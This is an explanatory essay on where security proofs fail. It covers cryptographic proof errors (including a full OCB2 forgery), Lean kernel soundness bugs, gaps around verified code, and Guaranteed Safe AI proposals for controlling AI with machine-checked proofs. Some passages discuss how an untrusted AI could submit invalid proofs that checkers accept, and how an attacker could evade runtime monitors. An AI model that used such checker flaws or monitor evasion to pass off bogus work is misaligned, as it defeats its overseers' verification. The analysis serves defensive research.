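Erbsen's theorem covers the processor's design but not the physical circuit built from it. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that a few cores in every several thousand machines silently gave wrong answers. One of these cores made errors in AES encryption that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the result, so a test that encrypted and decrypted on that core alone would have found nothing wrong. Decrypting the result on any other core produced gibberish.

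A factory could deliberately add faults to the chips it makes. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues built a chip with a tiny extra circuit that slowly gathers charge while a program repeats an unusual series of instructions. Once charged, the circuit gives the program the kernel's privileges. The circuit is absent from the processor's design, so no proof about the design could reveal it. Someone who holds the device can also make it skip an instruction by disturbing its power supply. The seL4 developers note that a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory without any attacker. Faults like these mainly threaten integrity, but they also threaten confidentiality if they disable the kernel's protections.

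A computer's sound and other physical emissions can reveal secrets. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from the sounds a laptop made while decrypting. Buckley and colleagues exclude sound, heat, power use and radio emissions from their proof because exploiting them generally requires an attacker to be nearby. Hertzbleed is an exception because it turns differences in power use into differences in time that an attacker can measure over a network. Emptying the caches doesn't stop this attack, so a system that needs protection must also keep its clock speed from depending on the data, for example by fixing it at a speed the processor can always sustain.

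## Where flaws in proved systems have been found

In most of the failures described so far, the proof was correct. The SSH and WPA2 proofs left out something attackers could do, and the processor leaks violated assumptions about hardware. Defenders of security proofs sometimes generalise from such cases and claim that proofs fail in their modelling assumptions and seldom in their logic. One way to test this claim is to sort known flaws by whether they were in the argument, the specification, code that the proof didn't cover, or the tools that check proofs and translate programs.

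### Errors in the argument

OAEP is a way of padding a message before encrypting it with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof in the random oracle model, and it became the industry standard. RSA is an example of a trapdoor permutation, a scrambling function that only the owner of a private key can undo. People believed the proof covered every trapdoor permutation and every attacker who can request decryptions of anything except the target ciphertext. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that nobody had proved this and showed that no proof of the usual kind could exist.

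Write ⊕ for the bit-by-bit combination used in the one-time pad. To encrypt a message, the sender adds some zeros to the end, picks a random r, and uses two public hash functions, G and H, to compute:

- s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r)
- t = r ⊕ H(s)

The sender then applies the permutation to s and t together. The receiver undoes the permutation, recovers r as t ⊕ H(s), combines s with G(r), and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

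The solver in the proof has no private key, so it answers decryption requests by watching which hash values the attacker looks up. The proof assumed that an attacker must look up G(r) to make the zeros come out right, so the solver would find r among the lookups. This assumption fails if the attacker builds a new ciphertext with the same r as the target ciphertext, because the challenger already used G(r) to produce the target. The attacker can get the right zeros without looking up G(r), and the solver cannot answer the request.

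Suppose the message is 10, followed by two zeros, r is 01 and G(01) is 0110. Then s = 1000 ⊕ 0110 = 1110. If H(1110) is 11, then t = 01 ⊕ 11 = 10. The attacker flips the first bit of s to get 0110. If H(0110) is 01, the attacker must also XOR t with 11 ⊕ 01 = 10, which makes t 00. The receiver computes 00 ⊕ 01 = 01, which is the original r, and then 0110 ⊕ 0110 = 0000. The last two bits are zeros, so the receiver returns the message 00. The attacker flips its first bit to recover the original message, 10.

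This attack needs a permutation that leaves s visible and lets anyone change the hidden t by a chosen amount. Shoup couldn't prove that such a permutation exists, but he showed that one does in a hypothetical world where everyone can query a certain oracle. A security proof that treats the permutation as a black box would also have to hold in that world, where the attack works, so no such proof is possible.

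RSA doesn't reveal s, and *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) soon gave a valid proof for OAEP with RSA. The proof assumes that nobody can recover even part of the permutation's input, which for RSA is equivalent to the usual assumption. Shoup remarks that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", and that the new reduction is too loose to guarantee much at typical key sizes. For about six years users relied on a theorem that nobody had proved, though this gap never put them in danger.

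OCB2 encrypts and authenticates data with a block cipher such as AES. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In autumn 2018, Inoue and Minematsu announced in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker could forge messages after a single encryption.

The attack is short enough to give in full. Let E be the block cipher under the secret key. OCB2 encrypts a nonce, a number that the sender never uses twice, to get a secret L. From L it derives masks 2L, 4L and so on by a kind of doubling, in which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let len be a fixed, public block that encodes the length of a full block. For a message of two full blocks, M1 and M2, the sender computes:

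- C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1)
- C2 = M2 ⊕ P, where P = E(4L ⊕ len)
- a tag that authenticates both blocks

If a ciphertext has only one block, C, the receiver computes the message as C ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) and accepts it if the tag equals E(6L ⊕ message). The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message in which M1 is len and M2 is any block the attacker knows. C1 is then 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len).
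2. The attacker sends the receiver the single block C1 ⊕ len, with the same nonce and the tag M2 ⊕ C2, which equals P.
3. The receiver computes the message as C1 ⊕ len ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len), which is 2L ⊕ len.
4. The receiver computes the correct tag as E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len). Since 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, this is E(4L ⊕ len), which is P, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

The forgery always works, whatever the cipher and key. Rogaway's proof used the masked cipher as a building block with two modes, one that applies the mask before and after encryption and one only before. He stated in his paper that it is secure only if nobody uses both modes on the same input, but he overlooked that a decryption request can break this rule, as step 2 does.

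Inoue and Minematsu were re-examining the proof for educational purposes when they found what looked like a tiny flaw. They tried to repair it because they believed the design was sound. Within about three weeks of their announcement, two other researchers had extended the attack to decrypt messages. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined the three reports and described a provably secure repair of OCB2. The repair uses the first mode in a few more places and adds one ⊕ per message.

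Some logical errors only weaken a guarantee. In 2012 Tetsu Iwata and colleagues found a false lemma in the proof for GCM, a mode that protects much of the web's traffic. In their corrected proof, the limit on an attacker's advantage was up to about 2^22 times higher. Three years later they and a new co-author reduced that factor to 32. Experts had read all these proofs, yet they took 14 years to find the mistake in the one for OCB2. These cases make it hard to accept the claim that proofs seldom fail in their logic, at least for cryptographic proofs that people write and check by hand.

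### What a proof checker removes and what it leaves

A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step in the OCB2 proof, because applying a lemma in one requires proving the lemma's conditions. Gilles Barthe and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof for OAEP in 2011.

Proof assistants are large programs with bugs, but most of those bugs can't make a false theorem pass. As in Isabelle, a small core called the kernel checks every step, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects any invalid proof the rest of the program produces. A bug in the kernel itself is more serious because it can let someone prove the proposition False, from which any statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls this a soundness bug, and such bugs are rare but do occur.

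They became less rare in 2026. Between 22 July and 14 September, the developers of Lean, the proof assistant used in both of those projects, released fixes for five flaws that made it possible to prove False. Four were in Lean's kernel and one was in its runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

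Ramana Kumar demonstrated the second bug by publishing a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to settle for decades, is that you eventually reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof defined a data type with an invalid term in a position that the kernel dropped before checking. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that this was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready one hour after the report.

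Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel should make such errors much less likely to matter, but Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean. Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained a term that triggered both bugs. The Lean project therefore advises people who check proofs from untrusted sources to keep Lean and nanoda up to date.

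Daniel Selsam at OpenAI reported the remaining three flaws, which he had found with the company's internal models. Exploiting the one in the runtime required at least 18 GB of free memory. Lean counts the references to each object, and an attacker who created enough of them could make the 32-bit counter wrap round, so that Lean freed memory it was still using. According to the Lean project, all three flaws need specially constructed input. A mathematician who writes ordinary source code won't trigger them by accident, so they matter mainly when a proof comes from someone who may want to cheat.

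A checker can also accept an invalid proof when its kernel has no bug. Some Lean proofs settle a step by running compiled code, which is safe only if the code matches its definition in the logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a tiny bogus proof that exploited a fault in a function for extracting substrings.

Another route is to add an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from a collection of test problems for AI systems. The axiom is that if a is greater than −1, then so is −a/(1 + a). This is true, because −a/(1 + a) equals −1 + 1/(1 + a), but Lean would also have accepted a false axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can catch an added one if they ask for the list and know which axioms to expect.

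### Bugs around verified programs

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep data consistent across several servers even when messages arrive late or servers fail. The team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and clients. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools.

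Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once. But the connecting code used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, and a duplicate could leave the servers with inconsistent data. One of IronFleet's tools could report a successful verification after the underlying prover had crashed. The team found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, but did find some in the unverified systems they examined for comparison. They then built a tool to test the assumptions around the proofs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

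The proved part of CompCert was tested harder. CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in compilers, and every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently miscompiled others.

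Csmith at first found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but they were in parts without a proof, such as the front end that reads C source code. In early 2011 Yang's team reported that the latest development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. The team found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, which are verified, although the other compilers had many bugs in theirs. They found a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which allowed an instruction to contain a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was correct for the model, but no real processor has such an instruction. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the code.

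HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has a similar record over a longer period, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* by Bhargavan (2026), one of its developers. A tool generates about 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. Another 1,800 lines of C, mostly for platform-specific details, have no proof. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it ordered the bytes of a number on platforms that the developers hadn't tested. The unverified C is only about 1% of the library, so the bugs were heavily concentrated there, though Bhargavan doesn't say how many there were.

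AI agents wrote the program and the proofs for lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break it in 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for bugs in what remained. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere.

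The first bug was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then copy in as much data as the file contained. A 156-byte ZIP file that falsely listed the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes could trigger the overflow, which could also affect other Lean programs. The second bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers, for which the agents had proved no theorems. It tried to reserve however much memory the header specified, so a small file could crash the program.

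### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a library that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two, of which nine were in unverified code. (Nadim Kobeissi's publications call the company CE Labs.)

*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, describes several of the nine. Hpke-rs stored its message counter in 32 bits but checked it against a limit of about 2^96, which a 32-bit number cannot reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would silently return to zero and the library would reuse its keystreams, as the WPA2 clients did. In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly reported an error for a forged ciphertext, but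 the unverified code around it then crashed the program because somebody had disabled the line that handled the error properly.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. The first concerned a step in ML-KEM that multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here half of 2^d, before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right value for a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. When d is 4 and x is 0, this gives 1,664 ÷ 16 = 104 instead of 0. The second error left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. The third was a lemma that certain 12-bit values fit into a single bit. The fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which some proofs took as an axiom.

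Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) acknowledges that in the three ML-KEM cases, the program people run was correct. A complete proof would have failed, because correct code can't match a wrong specification and nobody can prove a false lemma. The errors went undetected because the build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them. A status file in the project still listed two of the affected modules as verified for correctness.

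Bhargavan's account, published on 12 February 2026, attributes two of the bugs to unverified code, and he takes responsibility for one. He stresses that the guarantees cover only verified modules, promises clearer documentation, and writes that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied by publishing its three ML-KEM findings. It also complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them under another name. The hpke-rs advisory reproduced in Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* does credit Kobeissi with first reporting the counter overflow and a missing check on keys. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

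The two sides use "verified code" differently. Bhargavan's statement could still be true of running code whose proofs F* had actually checked, since none of the ML-KEM errors was in such code. But a user who trusted the status file could not tell which modules those were. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and also found that the two projects differ greatly in how they document what they have verified and in whether they rerun their proofs automatically.

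Kobeissi's firm then examined Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* for verification. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes five small programs written to expose gaps in the translation, three of which passed full verification. In one, the program should clear a certain bit of a secret key but sets it instead, and the next line tells the verifier to assume that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts what the verifier can derive from the code, and from that contradiction it can prove every later claim about the function.

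Another program exploits a difference between Rust's test builds, which Hax models, and the release builds that people run. When an addition overflows, Rust normally stops the program in a test build but silently wraps the result around in a release build. These programs are demonstrations and don't show that libcrux contains the same faults.

### Proving the wrong theorem

A machine can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is:

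*For any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original.*

This theorem would also be true of a program that compresses nothing and returns its input unchanged, so it proves less than most people would assume. It also doesn't cover compressed files that lean-zip didn't make, which an attacker would normally use against a decompressor. The agents proved other theorems about lean-zip, including some about the compression format, so its developers weren't relying on this one alone.

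The definitions behind a statement matter just as much. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication doesn't represent integer multiplication. Every theorem that mentions multiplication would then be about something else, even if the kernel checked its proof correctly. The ML-KEM specification had a small error of this kind, and a completed proof against it would have shown that a program rounds numbers wrongly.

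A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its conditions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the example of a theorem that any number both less than 0 and greater than 0 has property P. This is easy to prove for any P, because no such number exists. In a real specification, the conflicting conditions might be hundreds of lines apart. One can check for this problem by looking for a concrete case that meets all the conditions, or by using the prover to try to prove that there is none.

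On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green discusses the difficulty of checking results like two attacks that Anthropic published. Anyone can check the first, an attack on HAWK, by running its code against the small challenge version and seeing whether it recovers the key. The second is a faster attack on AES weakened to 7 rounds from the usual 10 or more. It takes about 2^89 operations, so nobody can run it, and people have to judge it from the analysis. Green thinks Lean proofs can help in such cases, but he warns that they are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. He adds that AI models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

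An expert must still read the theorem and its definitions, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. No program can do this reading with the certainty that the kernel provides for the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* recommends treating every new definition with the suspicion that mathematicians reserve for new axioms. Its two authors have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count as a flaw.

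### The cases by location

| Location | Cases |
|---|---|
| Argument | OAEP; OCB2; GCM; one false lemma in libcrux, which F* never checked |
| Specification or model | 3 of Fonseca's 16 bugs; CompCert's PowerPC model; 2 errors in HACL*; 3 in libcrux |
| Unverified code | 11 of Fonseca's 16 bugs; CompCert's front end; HACL*'s C code; 9 of Kobeissi's 13 vulnerabilities; lean-zip's header reader |
| Tools and runtime | 2 of Fonseca's 16 bugs; Hax; 5 ways to prove False in Lean; Lean's string function; Lean's memory overflow |

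Of the sources here, only Fonseca's team and Kobeissi counted bugs by location. Of the 29 bugs they counted, 20 were in unverified code, six in specifications, two in tools and one in a proof. These counts fit the claim that a proof's logic seldom fails, but only for machine-checked proofs. The three flawed arguments in cryptography were all handwritten.

These figures can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody has counted all the published security proofs or the attempts to find errors in them. Researchers also choose what to examine, and someone who expects bugs at the edge of a verified system will spend more time there. Kobeissi looked mainly at one company's libraries, which were still in an early release.

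The methods are also better at finding some kinds of error than others. Fuzzers detect crashes and wrong output, so they find faulty memory handling much more easily than a specification that omits a security requirement. A flawed proof of a secure scheme causes no crash or attack, so it may go unnoticed until someone rereads it. The proof of OCB2 might still be accepted if two researchers hadn't decided to study it again.

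## Whether attacker skill still matters once a system is proved

The researchers who broke OCB2 were rereading its proof for practice. Some AI researchers expect future attackers to be far more able and persistent than they were, and think only proofs will stop them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only mathematical proof can guarantee human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at most intellectual work. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or "do what is provably impossible".

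### Proof as a limit on intelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore ask an AI they don't trust for a program and a proof that the program is safe, and run the program only if the proof passes. George Necula proposed a version of this, called proof-carrying code, in 1998. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs whose proofs pass, and similar locks on drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories.

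They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no sequence of steps violates a safety property, a proof of that property exists. If there is no proof, some sequence of steps violates the property, and a sufficiently capable attacker may well find it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main claim is correct within a model. No attacker, however intelligent, can find a value of i that passes the check on the 100-entry table but lies outside the table. Their argument that nothing weaker than proof is enough is less convincing. If a random 128-bit password protects a computer, an outsider can get in by guessing it, so nobody can prove that outsiders never get in. Yet even the most intelligent attacker has only a 2^-128 chance of guessing it at the first attempt. Tegmark and Omohundro's own locks would need this kind of protection because they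 would check digital signatures. Forging a signature isn't provably impossible, and people only believe that it takes too much computation.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a group that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea into a scheme with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
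- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or a proved limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the verifier can check each output instead. Dalrymple and colleagues don't accept testing as a substitute for verification, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

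"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give. A level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The seL4 proofs come close to level 5 in how they treat user programs, which may do anything, but the proofs still need a model of the processor.

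### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has accurate enough models of the physical world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. The engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs in the lander's code wouldn't make it fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

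Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he thinks a world model has only "moved" the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He says the proposal that DNA synthesisers should make only sequences proved safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

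*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Ammann, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to synthesise the virus if one might. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but it would block some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that the check is beyond current abilities.

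This kind of caution deals well with quantities known to be uncertain, but it doesn't protect against an effect the modeller never thought of, such as a memory cell that changes because someone reads its neighbour. Ammann's second defence is a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a safer mode if they differ. This should catch many accidents, but a skilled attacker can try to keep the monitored values normal, as Eve did in the bright-light attack on quantum key distribution.

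Dalrymple and colleagues suggest quantifying the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a billion and n is one million, that bound is 99.9%. The formula works for random errors, but an attacker steers the system towards cases where the model is wrong, so ε depends on the attacker too. Stray radiation seldom flips a bit in a page table, but a Rowhammer program flips bits deliberately, so an estimate of ε based on accident records would be far too low.

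Omohundro, replying to Dickson, pointed out that engineers already build bridges that stand for generations, using rules whose limits they understand. A computer could prove that an AI's bridge design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof. But the rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and exploit a weakness the rules don't mention. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice won't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack that a specified class of adversaries could make.

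That brings back the class C, which limits the attacker. Ammann openly sets such a limit, saying that the approach isn't meant for AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles, and that it suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything that depends on what individual people do. She also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. That's a good reason to prefer it to an approach with hidden assumptions, but it gives no reason to think the assumptions will hold against someone trying to violate them.

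### A brittle kind of assurance

A 2016 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation said that formal methods can prove a system secure against all possible attacks "up to modeling assumptions". Murray and van Oorschot, who quote the report, call this form of assurance brittle because if one assumption fails, nobody can easily tell how much of the guarantee is left. For example, the seL4 confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off. Nobody had proved a version for people who need interrupts and care only about keeping memory separate, and it wasn't clear how much work that would take, though they might reasonably expect most of the theorem to hold.

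Proving a system secure can also involve changing it, and not always for the better. The seL4 team noted that the fixed schedule they had adopted for the confidentiality proof might leak information through timing. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse it with standard techniques. Their proof therefore applied to a modified version that nobody was running. Murray and van Oorschot call such a proof a "dangling proof", a term they credit to Virgil Gligor.

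### Four chances of a break

Suppose a proof's logic is valid, its hardness assumptions are true, its specification captures what users need, and nothing outside the model affects the result. An attacker then can't break the system, apart from the tiny chance of success that cryptographic theorems allow. So every break involves a failure of at least one of these conditions. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives:

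*Chance of a break ≤ chance of faulty logic + chance of a failed hardness assumption + chance of a wrong specification + chance of an exploitable model gap*

Murray and van Oorschot discuss treating proofs as probabilistic guarantees in roughly this way, but doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities without a great deal of data. The formula is still useful without numbers because it separates the chance that a flaw exists, which doesn't depend on the attacker, from the chance that a particular attacker will find and use it. However skilled the attacker, the chance of a successful attack can't exceed the chance that a flaw exists, and skill determines how close it gets to that limit.

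A more skilled attacker is more likely to find a logical error in a published proof and turn it into an attack. If a program has checked the proof, there is usually no such error to find. The exception is when the attacker supplies the proof and can search for an invalid one that the checker accepts. This could happen under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to accept proofs from an untrusted AI.

Using several checkers helps. Lean (2026) names four, written in three programming languages. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their bugs were unrelated, only one bad proof in a million would pass both. But an attacker doesn't submit bad proofs at random, and the fake Collatz proof got past two checkers.

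Attacker skill matters most directly when a proof assumes that a problem is hard, because a fast way to solve it may exist and a skilled attacker is more likely to find it. In 2026, AI helped find an attack on HAWK that two rounds of expert review had missed. More computing power helps too. This risk doesn't arise for a kernel like seL4, because its proofs don't assume that any problem is hard.

**Wrong specifications.** *Prover is the judge* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote an SSH program together with proofs. The agent put two hash inputs in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys. Every proof passed, and so did the opening handshake, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH. A mistake that stops honest users from communicating is found quickly, but a missing protection doesn't interfere with their communication, so an attacker may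 be the first to notice it.

Exploiting a wrong specification may take little skill. The attacker who turned the broker's "buy" into "sell" only had to flip one bit. Noticing the mistake by reading the specification alone can be much harder. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it.

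When the seL4 team published their confidentiality proof, they warned that it might miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found one on the Arm platform they had verified. Arm processors keep a flag that helps a program detect interference between reading a memory location and writing to it. The kernel didn't clear this flag when it switched threads, so one thread could conceivably use it to signal to a thread that was supposed to be isolated from it. The theorem remained true because its model didn't include the flag. The team later used a detailed model of Arm's instructions to check for similar omissions.

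More skilled attackers know more about how processors actually behave, and they can measure smaller effects and combine them. Every model leaves something out, so the upper limit on this term may be close to 1, especially for keeping secrets on a processor that runs hostile programs. An attacker able to discover new physics, the kind Ammann excludes, would find gaps that nobody else could look for.

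### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a tested system still has 40 exploitable flaws after its makers have fixed every flaw they could find. Suppose also that a proved system has at most one flaw of each of the four kinds, with a 0.5% chance of a flaw in the logic, 1% in the hardness assumption, 3.5% in the specification and 15% in the model. These chances add up to 20%.

Let p be the chance that an attacker finds and exploits any given flaw within a year. A more skilled attacker has a higher p. If the flaws are independent, the chance of breaking the tested system is 1 − (1 − p)^40. For the proved system, it is at most 0.2 × p.

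| Attacker's chance per flaw (p) | Tested system | Proved system, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 98.5% | 2% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Skill still matters against the proved system, and proportionally it matters more than against the tested one. Between the top row and the bottom row, the limit on the risk to the proved system rises a thousandfold, while the risk to the tested system rises only about 25-fold, because even a moderately good attacker is almost certain to break it. But the perfect attacker still fails against the proved system at least four times out of five.

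Suppose that the model certainly has an exploitable gap, so the 15% becomes 100%. The limit for the proved system is then 1.05 × p. Against the weakest attacker it is about 0.1%, still far below 3.9%. Against the perfect attacker there is no limit. The proof can't be used to determine whether 15% or 100% is nearer the truth. To find out, somebody has to examine the hardware and how people use the system.

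### Cheaper proofs and faster attackers

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software to be part of this comparison. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post, estimated from limited data that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so by that estimate proving it would take 16 million times the effort. Even if seL4 could now be verified in eight person-years, Linux would take 128 million. The post gave 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speedup from AI over the next few years.

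In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger gain. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. One agent wrote specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) reports that five people completed the proof work in four weeks without writing any of the proofs by hand.

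The original seL4 proof was 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, compared with about 20 person-weeks for the AI-written proof here. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because machine-written proofs may be wordier and the 20 weeks exclude the work of building the agents. Still, an estimated speed-up of 3 to 10 times now looks much too low.

The theorems cover an attacker who controls the network and the servers and may steal some keys. They show, for example, that earlier messages stay secret after such a theft. They apply to the compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler. But the four terms are all still there:

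| Term | In the Signal proofs |
|---|---|
| Logic | Lean's kernel must be sound |
| Hardness | Some theorems treat the cryptography as perfect, and others consider only attackers with conventional computers |
| Specification | People must trust about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions |
| Model | It relies on about 8,000 lines describing machine instructions, and leaves out side channels |

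The proofs don't cover the code that generates keys, and they rely on unproved assumptions about the underlying cryptographic functions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the verified program was a small harness for one-to-one messaging and didn't include all of libsignal.

To test the specifications, the researchers put two long-fixed vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out real flaws, though the test covered only flaws that were already known. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified.

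Schneier welcomed the work in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), but a commenter, Clive Robinson, asked who would read six million lines. Nobody has to, because Lean checks them. The 26,000 trusted lines are a more serious burden, since they make up only 0.4% of the total but are more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification. Human experts reviewed every specification, and others can now do the same because DeepMind has published them.

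AI can also avoid the need to write specifications. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a tool that automatically attaches a condition to each dangerous operation. A language model must then prove that its code satisfies those conditions. In a test, this ruled out path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The method covers only dangers that someone has already listed.

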